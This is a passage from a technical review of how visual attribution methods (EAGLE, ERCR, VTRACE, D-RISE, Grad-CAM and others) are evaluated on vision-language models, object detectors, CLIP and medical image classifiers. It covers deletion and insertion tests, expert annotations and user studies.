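The table has no random baseline, but comparing the insertion and deletion areas gives a rough one. If both tests use the same replacement value, a random order gives equal areas on average, because both then average the score over random sets of visible regions. LLaVA-CAM's two areas differ by only 0.002 on answers and 0.014 on captions, so its ranking was hardly better than random. On the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, LLaVA-CAM did worse than random on captions, with an insertion area of 0.498 and a deletion area of 0.556. The gap between EAGLE's two areas is therefore more informative than its lead over LLaVA-CAM. On answers, that gap rises from 0.083 with all tokens to 0.223 with sensitive ones.

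The rule for choosing sensitive tokens has weaknesses. A word that starts at 0.15 can't fall by 0.2, so the rule tends to leave out words the model was unsure about. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that comparing the full image with no image is unreliable, because a word's probability can rise and then fall as regions appear. For this reason, they measure a word's reliance on the image with a different score, which adds up how far the probability rises above its lowest point as regions appear in EAGLE's order:

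$$I_t = \sum_{r} \Big(p_t(\pi_{:r}) - \min_j p_t(\pi_{:j})\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{:r}$ is the set of the first $r$ regions, and $p_t(\pi_{:r})$ is the probability of token $t$ when only those regions are visible. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.5 without the image, then 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 as four regions are revealed one at a time. The probability is the same with the full image as with no image, so the word would not count as sensitive, but its influence score is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7. The score shows that the image affects the word, although some of the variation may come from the model reacting to an image with most of its regions missing.

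A word can also depend on the image through earlier words. One caption in the paper reads "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves". The model has already written "banana tree" when it reaches "bananas", so the word may stay likely even if the bananas are removed from the image. Fixed-prefix scoring of "bananas" would then suggest a language prior, although the information about bananas came only from the photograph. Scoring the whole caption would include this dependence on the image, because "banana" would become less likely where it first appears.

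### Object words and other words

Scoring one word at a time avoids the dilution. In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests only on caption words that match an annotated object in COCO. They removed or restored only the top 10%, 20% and 30% of pixels because they expected larger changes to reflect damage to the image more than the quality of the map.

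The method, ERCR, builds on the logit lens. A vision-language model represents each patch of an image internally as a list of numbers. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to that list and reads off the score for a chosen word, such as "umbrella". The scores for all the patches form a map, which ERCR averages over three sizes of the image so that it depends less on where the patch boundaries fall. ERCR then combines the maps for earlier words into one and subtracts from the new map the part that this combined map can explain.

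The table shows the average fall in log-probability after removing the top 10% of pixels, so larger values are better. CAM and TAM are earlier methods that also read scores from internal states, and TAM already corrects for earlier words, but more simply.

| Model | CAM | TAM | ERCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.871 | 0.942 | 1.205 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.164 | 0.758 | 1.043 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.123 | 1.067 | 1.242 |
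| InternVL3-2B | 0.188 | 0.968 | 1.260 |

A fall of 1.205 nats leaves a word with 30% of its original probability, and a fall of 0.942 nats leaves it with 39%. The three methods rank in the same order on all four models, which is better agreement than in many of the classifier benchmarks. But the gaps between the methods vary a great deal from model to model. CAM almost matches TAM on Qwen2-VL-2B but has little effect on the InternVL models, so someone who tested only the Qwen model would badly overrate CAM.

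Restoring only a small share of the pixels was a sensible choice because it made the difference between methods easier to see. On Qwen2-VL-2B, restoring the top 10% of pixels raised the log-probability by 2.209 with ERCR and 1.786 with CAM. At 30%, the gains were nearly equal, at 2.825 and 2.736.

Liang and colleagues also compare the maps with object outlines. Their main measure combines two scores. One is the overlap between an object word's map and the object, and the other is higher when the maps of words such as "with" and "on" highlight very little. On COCO with Qwen2-VL-2B, ERCR raised the combined score from TAM's 39.1 to 44.5. Most of that gain came from the second score, which rose from 68.4 to 91.6, while object overlap rose only from 27.4 to 29.4. On InternVL2.5-2B, object overlap rose more, from 21.4 to 30.6.

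Rewarding empty maps assumes that these words don't depend on the image, but a model needs the image to choose between a cat "on" a table and a cat "under" it. The deletion tests cover only object words, so they can't show whether ERCR's almost empty maps for "on" are correct. Liang and colleagues suggest testing words for relations and actions in future work. They also acknowledge that subtracting the maps of earlier words can remove real evidence when two words refer to the same part of the image, as "banana" and "bananas" do.

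The two papers disagree about how well TAM works on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model. Chen and colleagues found that TAM did worse on it than the average random order, with an insertion area (0.386) below its deletion area (0.416). Liang and colleagues found that TAM's overlap with objects was slightly higher on LLaVA-1.5-7B than on Qwen2-VL-2B (27.7 against 27.4). These measures differ, but Chen and colleagues also found poor localisation, with TAM's highest point inside the object's box only 18% of the time. Differences in implementation, such as the choice of layer, may explain the conflict.

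### Ranking image and text together

Attribution methods that score image patches and prompt words on the same scale tend to rank the words higher. In one example from *Tracing the Evidence*, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two existing methods ranked no image patch among their top ten tokens, which were mostly option letters, punctuation and words from the question. The paper argues that such rankings hide visual evidence and proposes a method called VTRACE to correct them.

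VTRACE first measures how much each token contributes directly to every later token, which gives a matrix $W$. It rescales the matrix and adds up all the indirect routes:

$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose a patch showing an officer's cap contributes 0.05 directly to the answer. It also contributes 0.5 to the word "wearing" and 0.5 to the word "badge" in the model's reasoning, and these words contribute 0.3 and 0.4 to the answer. Adding the direct route and the two routes through these words gives a total of 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40. If the method counted only direct contributions, a patch of wall that contributes 0.1 directly and nothing by other routes would outrank the cap. In a real example of this kind, the cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st when the researchers followed the strongest route, and 2nd when they added up all the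 routes.

VTRACE then sets the balance between image and text by measuring how far the log-probability of the response falls without the image ($D_I$), without the text of the question ($D_T$) and without both ($D_{IT}$). The image's contribution is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\big)$$

If the falls are 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0, the image's contribution is 0.8 and the text's is 1.2, so the image should get 40% of the total attribution. If the original scores add up to 1 for the image and 9 for the text, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 6, which doesn't change their order.

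The researchers ran deletion and insertion tests in two versions, one removing only image patches and the other removing both patches and question words. In the joint test on Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE's average insertion area was 7.1% higher than the best existing method's, and its deletion area was 18% lower. VTRACE also led on Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-8B.

Most of this gain comes from including the indirect routes. Without them, the joint insertion area fell from 0.610 to 0.470 and the deletion area rose from 0.187 to 0.273. Without the step that rebalances image and text, the areas changed only to 0.602 and 0.200. These results support the claim that methods miss evidence passing through the model's own reasoning much more strongly than the claim that ranking image patches low is a serious error.

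Part of the imbalance may also come from how the test treats the two kinds of input. The researchers blur image patches but replace question words with an empty padding token. Blurring keeps a patch's colour and rough shape, but padding removes the word completely, so the joint test tends to favour rankings that put words first. The image's share of the attribution may also be split among more units. For example, if an image with 176 patches gets 40% of the attribution and a 20-word question gets 60%, the average patch gets 0.23% and the average word gets 3%. Most of the top ten could then be words even if the method had divided the credit correctly. Reporting the image's total share alongside a separate map for the image would avoid comparing patches with words.

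### What the model would have said instead

Fixed-prefix scoring measures how likely the original answer still is, but not what the model would write for the altered image. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the model might now write "cat", "blanket" or "puppy". If it wrote "puppy", it would still have recognised the animal, so the fall would overstate the loss of evidence. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 might not change the answer.

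Removing part of an image also makes the probabilities of later words harder to interpret. Once the dog is removed, the tester still measures the probability of "sofa" after the words "A dog is lying on the", though the model might never have begun that sentence for the edited image. The probability now depends on text that contradicts the image, and that combination may be unlike anything in the model's training data, as a blacked-out image may be.

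Letting the model write a new answer avoids both problems, but the tester then has to compare two texts, which may differ in wording and agree in content, or the reverse. Nguyen's argument that a new answer needs a new explanation also holds here. The two procedures measure different things, and both are easiest to use on yes-or-no questions.

Researchers have tested attribution methods on object hallucination, where a model reports an object that isn't in the image. The POPE benchmark consists of questions about whether a named object is present, and RePOPE is a version with corrected labels. Chen and colleagues took RePOPE questions that a model had answered wrongly, either by missing an object or by inventing one. They used the attribution method EAGLE to find the regions behind each error, removed them step by step and checked the model's new answer. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing at most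 10% of the regions corrected about twice as many errors with EAGLE as with the next-best method. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 had reported a snowboard, and EAGLE's map highlighted a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 found a spoon only after the researchers removed the head of the fork that partly covered it.

In their July 2026 paper on initialisation, Gu and colleagues tried to correct such errors with a single mask. Their method, TRACE (unrelated to VTRACE), searches for a fixed number of regions that, shown alone, make the correct answer most likely. It starts with random sets of regions, keeps the best ones, and draws new sets that favour the regions in those sets. The masks corrected 255 of 270 errors (94%) by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 (96%) by LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ corrected between 68% and 73%, even though an error counted as corrected if any step of their rankings produced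 the correct answer.

These rates don't measure how well a method found the cause of an error. On the RePOPE questions, LLaVA-CAM had an insertion area of 0.375 and a deletion area of 0.392 on the Qwen model, and IGOS++ had 0.372 and 0.387. Both rankings were therefore about as good as random, yet each method corrected around 70% of the errors at some point. A random order would probably do about as well, because it seems that hiding almost any large part of the image can change many of these wrong answers.

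TRACE's higher rate should also be treated with caution because its search uses the correct answer and tries many masks before returning the best one. The "single" mask has therefore already been selected by almost the same test. A useful control would run an equally long search on questions the model had answered correctly, looking for masks that make it answer wrongly. The most informative cases would be those where the model had correctly answered that an object was absent. If the search could easily make the model report the object in those cases too, a successful correction would be weak evidence about what caused the original error. Testers should also report invented and missed objects separately, because hiding an object is an easy way to turn "yes" into "no".

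### The cost of searching

EAGLE took an average of 436 seconds to explain a caption from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 22 seconds for LLaVA-CAM and 63 seconds for IGOS++. But it needed only 18 GB of memory, while LLaVA-CAM needed 47 GB and IGOS++ needed 97 GB. With 64 regions, EAGLE's search runs the model 4,160 times. Explaining every word separately would multiply the number of runs by the number of words.

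PhaseWin needs fewer runs, and Gu and colleagues report that it stays close to the greedy search on captions from Qwen2.5-VL. They also prove that a common justification for greedy search doesn't apply to scores of the kind EAGLE uses. The justification is a theorem that guarantees good results if each region adds less as more regions become visible. These scores can't meet that condition unless every region always adds the same amount.

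The reason is easy to check. Let $G(S)$ be the summed probability of the chosen tokens when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and let $V$ be the set of all regions. Apart from a constant, EAGLE's score is $G(S) - G(V \setminus S)$, so adding a region $e$ to an empty image raises it by

$$G(\{e\}) - G(\varnothing) + G(V) - G(V \setminus \{e\})$$

Adding the same region last, when all the others are visible, raises the score by exactly the same amount. So if a region's contribution could only shrink as others appeared, it would have to stay constant throughout.

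Without that guarantee, a greedy search could miss regions that matter only in combination. The loss on POPE seems small, since starting the greedy search from a TRACE mask raised its insertion area on Qwen2.5-VL-3B only from 0.931 to 0.935. But a yes-or-no question about one object is an easy case, and answers that relate several objects may depend more on combinations of regions.

### Models that score a match

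CLIP and similar models don't write text. CLIP turns an image into one vector, $u$, and a text into another, $v$, and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A tester can apply the usual deletion test by keeping the text fixed and removing parts of the image, but the result depends on the text. In their PhaseWin experiments, Gu and colleagues used CLIP to classify ImageNet images by picking the class whose description best matched each image. For 2,000 images that CLIP misclassified, they explained both the label it chose and the correct one. With a greedy search, the average insertion area was 0.684 for the wrong label and 0.483 for the correct one. CLIP had given the correct label a lower probability from the start, and low scores produce small insertion areas, as they do on detectors, so the maps for that label are not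 necessarily worse.

Removing parts of the image and parts of the text separately can't show which word the model matched to which region. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a ball, and the text is "a dog with a ball". In model A, half the score comes from matching the dog to the word "dog" and half from matching the ball to "ball". Model B wrongly matches the dog to "ball" and the ball to "dog". In both models, the score falls from 1 to 0.5 if either object or either word is removed, so the two models have identical image maps, text maps and deletion curves.

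To tell the models apart, the tester has to remove a region $i$ and a word $j$ together and compute the interaction:

$$s - s_{-i} - s_{-j} + s_{-ij}$$

For the dog and the word "dog", model A gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, because removing both breaks only one match. Model B gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, because removing both breaks two matches. With 50 regions and 10 words, the tester would need 500 joint removals, which is feasible because CLIP can encode each altered image and text once and compare all the pairs. In real texts, deleting a word can change the meaning of the rest, so replacing "dog" with "cat" may be a cleaner test.

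The same problem affects models that write answers. If an image shows two cups and someone asks about the object to the left of the red cup, they need to know whether the model linked "red cup" to the correct one. An attribution map that highlights both cups doesn't show this.

### Checks for a vision-language explanation

All the models that generate text in these studies are open and fairly small. The deletion tests cover models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Liang and colleagues' comparison with object outlines includes models with up to 13 billion. The newest models tested are Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Fixed-prefix scoring requires the probability of an answer the tester has chosen. Commercial services often don't provide this probability, and testers then have to compare newly generated answers instead. Larger models may rely more on language priors because they store more knowledge,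 or rely less on them because they interpret images better, so the results for small models don't establish how well a method will work on larger ones.

Before computing a map, the tester should record each word's probability with the original image, with a blank image and with an unrelated photograph. The photograph is included because a blank image is itself an unusual input. If a word's probability hardly changes with either replacement, the image probably has little direct influence on it, and a bright heatmap would be misleading. The tester should then check whether the word follows from something the model wrote earlier, as "bananas" did.

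The tester should choose which words to explain before seeing any maps and report their scores separately from the average over the whole answer. Random removal should be the baseline, since some published methods barely beat it. Asking a second question about the same image is also useful when the answer depends on a different object, because the map should move to that object. This is easy to score on images with known object positions, such as those in CLEVR-XAI.

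Finally, the tester should remove the highlighted regions and rerun the model, then do the same with random regions of equal area. If the model samples its words, the tester should repeat both steps several times, because the answer can vary for the same image.

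## Comparison with human annotations and studies with users

Researchers can compare an attribution map with a region that a person drew, such as the outline of a tumour. They can also test whether seeing the map helps people do a task better, such as spotting the model's mistakes.

Comparing an attribution map with a region drawn by an annotator measures plausibility. The comparison needs no participants and no further runs of the model, and it can show that a map is blurred or on the wrong object. It can't show that the model used the region, because the annotator marked the object without looking at the model. A study with users measures usefulness, which faithfulness doesn't guarantee, because a faithful map is useless if people misread it. An unfaithful map can also help users if it happens to mark the right place.

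### The pointing game on detectors

The pointing game saturates on classifiers when objects fill most of the image, because almost any point lands on the object. It has a different problem on detectors, which already output the object's location as a bounding box.

In the D-RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues ran the pointing game on YOLOv3's detections in COCO. The peak of the D-RISE map fell inside the annotated box 96.6% of the time and inside the object's outline 84.6% of the time. Plain gradients scored 73.0% and 52.0%, and Grad-CAM scored 52.3% and 42.1%.

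Yamauchi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 1,000 detections by DETR. They also measured the share of each map's total attribution that fell inside the box. The VX-CODE row below is for the version that removes patches.

| Method | Peak inside box | Peak inside outline | Share of attribution inside box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.321 | 0.242 | 0.194 |
| ODAM | 0.602 | 0.455 | 0.315 |
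| D-RISE | 0.889 | 0.769 | 0.130 |
| VX-CODE | 0.965 | 0.953 | 0.644 |

Yamauchi and colleagues used only detections whose IoU with the annotated box was above 0.8, which makes a high score very easy to get. If the centre of a predicted box lay outside the annotated box, at least half of the predicted box would too, and the IoU could be at most 0.5. The centre of every predicted box they used must therefore lie inside the annotated box. A single dot at that centre would score 1.00 in the first column, better than every method in the table, without showing anything about how the detector works. Shading the predicted box evenly would score above 0.80 in the last column, again better than every method.

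An object's outline is a harder target than its bounding box, because the centre of the box can fall outside a bent or branching object. Scoring against the outline still gives no credit for highlighting context around the object.

VX-CODE has a further advantage because, for boxes that cover up to 20% of the image, it searches only patches whose centres lie within the box or within a seventh of the image's width and height from it. Suppose a box in the middle of the image is 20% as wide and 25% as high as the image, and so covers 5% of its area. The search then covers about 26% of the image, and a patch picked at random from that area would fall inside the box about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The restriction saves computing time, but it also rules out distant context before the search begins.

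D-RISE is the best of the six existing methods in the first two columns of the full comparison and the worst in the last. Random masks leave a constant positive background in a map, as with RISE on the disconnected photographs, and this may explain its low share in the last column even when the map ranks the pixels well.

### When the evidence lies outside the box

Petsiuk and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images with a coloured dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When they placed the dot on an empty part of a scene, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map correctly highlighted the dot. The pointing game can't score this map because there is no annotated hydrant to compare it with.

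Yamauchi and colleagues put a square just outside the upper right corner of each box. About 70% of the training images had the square. The rest showed objects of the same classes without a square or an annotation, so DETR learned to treat them as background. Its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, was 83.4 on test images with the square and 34.7 on images without it.

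D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ tended to highlight only the square. On the deletion test, both did better than VX-CODE for all seven object classes. For dogs, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.014 for D-RISE, 0.019 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.040 for VX-CODE.

These maps wrongly leave out the dog, though. The detection depended on both the dog and the square, so removing either destroyed it. The omission shows up in the insertion test, where the area is 0.690 for D-RISE and 0.840 for VX-CODE. The pointing game would penalise the maps for highlighting the square rather than for leaving out the dog.

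### A detector that finds two nodules where there is one

*Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2023) applied attribution methods to a detector that looks for nodules in ultrasound images. Medical experts marked the nodules in its dataset of 14,171 images from 970 patients. In one example, the detector drew two boxes, but only the left one contained a nodule. D-RISE gave a separate map for each box. The other methods for explaining detections highlighted both places at once, because they explained why the image as a whole contained a nodule.

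The table shows three comparisons with the experts' boxes, in percent. The "overlap" column gives the IoU after an automatic threshold turns the map into a region, and the next column uses only the top-ranked pixels. The drop is the detector's average loss of confidence when the map is applied to the input image as a mask, so lower is better.

| Method | Share of attribution inside box | Overlap | Top-ranked pixels inside box | Drop | Seconds per map |
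|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 48.6 | 45.2 | 60.5 | 26.9 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 52.1 | 49.6 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 0.8 |
| RISE | 17.0 | 12.1 | 62.4 | 4.2 | 245 |
| D-RISE | 17.5 | 12.1 | 63.4 | 2.3 | 319 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM-type methods are more plausible and that RISE and D-RISE are more faithful, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. D-RISE also agrees best with the experts when only the ranking of the pixels counts. Its poor results in the first two columns probably come from its positive background values. These values may also explain its excellent drop score, because a map that dims the image without hiding much can do well on this kind of measure, as the worthless HalfCAM maps did.

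Nguyen and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM++ as the default because it is fast and its explanations are plausible, and D-RISE when each nodule needs its own explanation. But a doctor most needs an explanation when deciding whether a particular nodule is real, and Grad-CAM++ would not explain that nodule separately.

The D-RISE map can show which tissue led to the false box, but this is of limited help if the tissue also looks like a nodule to the doctor. Comparing the map with expert annotations can't help, because the experts drew no box where there was no nodule. An evaluation limited to correct detections, as in the DETR comparison, leaves out all such cases.

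### Expert outlines on medical scans

Papers on medical classifiers often present agreement with experts as evidence that a model is interpretable. *HybridCATNet*, a paper on a pneumonia classifier, compares Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' annotations on 300 chest X-rays. The maps covered more than 70% of the annotated area in 92.7% of cases, and clinicians rated them 4.6 out of 5. The maps therefore look right to doctors, but a classifier could produce such maps and still rely partly on other information.

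When the maps being compared come from different models, it is also hard to separate the effect of the attribution method from that of the model. *MedicalPatchNet* introduces a chest X-ray classifier that produces its own maps, and compares them with Grad-CAM-type maps of a different classifier, EfficientNet-B0, using expert outlines from the CheXlocalize X-ray dataset. If one set of maps fits the outlines better, the reason may be a better attribution method or a classifier that relies more on signs of disease.

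Work on the baseline for integrated gradients conflicts most sharply with deletion tests. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that a black image is a poor baseline in medicine because dark areas can matter for diagnosis. In recordings of oesophageal pressure, for example, missing pressure waves can indicate disease and appear as low values. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these values little or no attribution.

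As an alternative baseline, they used a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same scan. They tried an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it. The table gives the share of attribution that falls outside the annotated region, so a lower share means better agreement with the annotation.

| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
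|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The healthy baselines help, although most of the attribution still lies outside the annotated region on all three datasets. Some of the improvement would occur whatever the classifier relied on, because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the change in each pixel, and the generators changed each pixel 1.7 to 5.4 times as much inside the region as outside it. The classifier's gradients must also contribute, because a map of the raw changes alone had 87% to 97% of its total outside the region.

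Geiger and colleagues then tested whether maps that agree with experts do better on deletion tests. They took the maps made with a black baseline and set every value outside the region experts had annotated to zero. These maps did not do consistently well on any of the three datasets, and the results changed with the replacement value.

They give two possible reasons. The classifier may use information outside the region, or the removal may damage the scan so badly that the drop in confidence is a poor measure of the pixels' importance. A third possibility is that the ranking inside the region was poor, since it still came from the black baseline. Geiger and colleagues couldn't distinguish between their two explanations, so they relied on the outlines rather than deletion tests to measure medically meaningful attribution.

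Their worry about damage is reasonable, given how badly black patches distorted the test on breast MRI scans. But if the classifier uses something outside the annotated region, users need to know, and the outlines can't show it. A better test would be to paste tissue from the healthy versions into the annotated region only and leave the rest of the scan unchanged. If the classifier still predicted the disease, it would probably be relying on something outside the region. If its confidence fell sharply, the annotated region was necessary, though other regions might still have contributed.

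### Training a model to produce the expected map

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, build the experts' boxes into training. They trained 224 chest X-ray classifiers, covering seven diseases, eight forms of the training objective and four strengths of supervision. Apart from a standard version for comparison, the objective adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

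$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i h_i m_i}{\sum_i h_i}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if location $i$ is in the half of the X-ray with the highest Grad-CAM values and 0 otherwise, $m_i$ is 1 inside a radiologist's box, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the highlighted half lies mostly inside the boxes. It can't reach zero if the boxes are small; for example, if they cover 10% of the X-ray, at most a fifth of the highlighted half can lie inside them.

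The fraction in the penalty is also one of the paper's three measures of explanation quality, so a good score on it would be weak evidence of a better explanation. Oddly, raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1 lowered this measure on average, although it increased the share of the map's total attribution inside the boxes. This is possibly because $h_i$ jumps between 0 and 1, so the published formula provides no useful gradient for training the network.

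A third measure, coverage, counts a box as found if at least 1% of it lies in the highlighted half of the map. Almost any map spread over the X-ray would meet this threshold, and the standard classifiers, whose maps were diffuse, scored fairly high.

In the example Faruqui and Dubey show, for fluid around the lungs, the penalty lowered peak accuracy by about 1%. That would be a small loss if the classifier had stopped using irrelevant cues, but they report no deletion test, so it isn't clear that the classifiers' reasoning changed along with their maps. Each cell in the last layer of a deep network can draw on a much larger part of the image than its position suggests, so a cell inside the box could carry information about a medical tube outside it. Grad-CAM would then highlight the area inside the box. Faruqui and Dubey describe the result as better "spatial faithfulness", but they measured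 plausibility.

### What people do with the maps

Petsiuk and colleagues asked 32 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare D-RISE maps of two detectors, YOLOv3 and the less accurate YOLOv3-Tiny (mean average precision of 55.3% and 33.1%, respectively). The study used 242 objects that both detectors had found correctly, so participants couldn't tell the detectors apart by their results. Each object received five responses. Participants preferred the better detector's map in 50.2% of cases and the weaker detector's map in 27.4%.

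The maps therefore carried some information about which detector was better. Because every map came from D-RISE, the study doesn't show that D-RISE is better than other methods. It also doesn't show that people can use the maps to spot a detector's errors, since every detection was correct. The participants may simply have preferred maps that covered the object neatly.

The thyroid study asked 16 people, only three of them radiologists, to rate their trust in each kind of map from 1 to 5. D-RISE got the highest ratings for both correct and false detections, with the middle half of the ratings between 4 and 5 in each case. Participants saw the correct answer next to the detector's, so a high rating for a false detection may mean that the map explained the mistake well rather than that their trust was misplaced. The survey can't show whether a doctor who didn't know the answer would have rejected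 the false nodule.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured users' performance rather than their opinions, recruiting 950 people for 19 small studies of image classifiers. In one task, participants saw a photograph, an attribution map and the prediction without its class name, and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, they judged 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones to be right. On an equal mix of the two, their accuracy would have been 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

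Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. But no group in the study judged the predictions without maps, so people might have accepted just as many without them. The result is better evidence that the maps failed to expose errors than that they increased trust.

In another task, participants saw maps for four possible bird species and chose the species they thought was correct. They succeeded in 71.2% of cases when the classifier was right but in only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked which species the classifier had chosen, they succeeded in 53.6% of the cases in which it was wrong. They could therefore learn something from the maps about what the classifier had chosen, but almost nothing about whether it was right. A faithful method can still fail users in this way, because a map for a wrong prediction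 may look as sensible as a map for a correct one.

Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and three measures, including the pointing game, of how well the Grad-CAM map matched the object. So a map's closer match to human annotations is poor evidence that people will respond to it differently.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which are unreliable, and hides some of the information the models use. The second criticism concerns classifiers that compare an image with stored examples, so it doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

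Maps may be more useful to specialists. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* cites a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which 10 of 13 physicians (77%) were more accurate with visual explanations. If the explanations had no effect and each physician was equally likely to improve or get worse, ten or more would improve about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence. Such a study also has to show physicians the model's prediction both with and without the explanations, because the prediction alone may make them more accurate.

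Participants in *HIVE* said they would switch from a model with explanations to one without only if the latter was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones. People with this preference could choose a less accurate model to get maps that don't help them find its errors.

None of these user studies involved a segmentation or vision-language model, and the two on detectors asked participants for their opinions. The *HIVE* task would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show radiologists both boxes from the thyroid example without saying which was real, give attribution maps to half of them, and count how often each group rejected the false box.

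### Whether experts' agreement is the right standard

The argument for expert agreement is based on how doctors use attribution maps. Geiger and colleagues argue that attribution in the wrong place can draw a doctor's attention to irrelevant tissue. Faruqui and Dubey add that a diagnostic model should rely on the disease rather than on accidental features of its training images. On this view, a map that highlights a hospital's label on an X-ray is unacceptable in a clinic, even if it is faithful to the model.

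The opposing argument is that a hospital needs to see such a map before it buys the model. Petsiuk and colleagues showed with a dot, and Yamauchi and colleagues with a square, that a detector can depend on something no annotator would mark. Anyone who chose an attribution method by its agreement with annotations would tend to reject the methods that reveal such dependence.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether the model or the attribution method is being evaluated. Suppose a map highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray. If other tests have shown that the method is faithful on this classifier, the poor agreement with experts is evidence against the classifier. If nobody has tested the method, either could be at fault. A map that matches the expert's outline is also ambiguous when the method is untested, because an unfaithful method may highlight whatever stands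 out in the scan.

Expert agreement is therefore a reasonable requirement for a clinical model, but only when the maps come from a method that has passed tests of faithfulness. It is a poor way to choose the method. When the experts' outlines and a deletion test disagree, as they did for Geiger and colleagues, neither should be trusted by default, because either a shortcut in the classifier or a badly designed deletion test can cause the disagreement.
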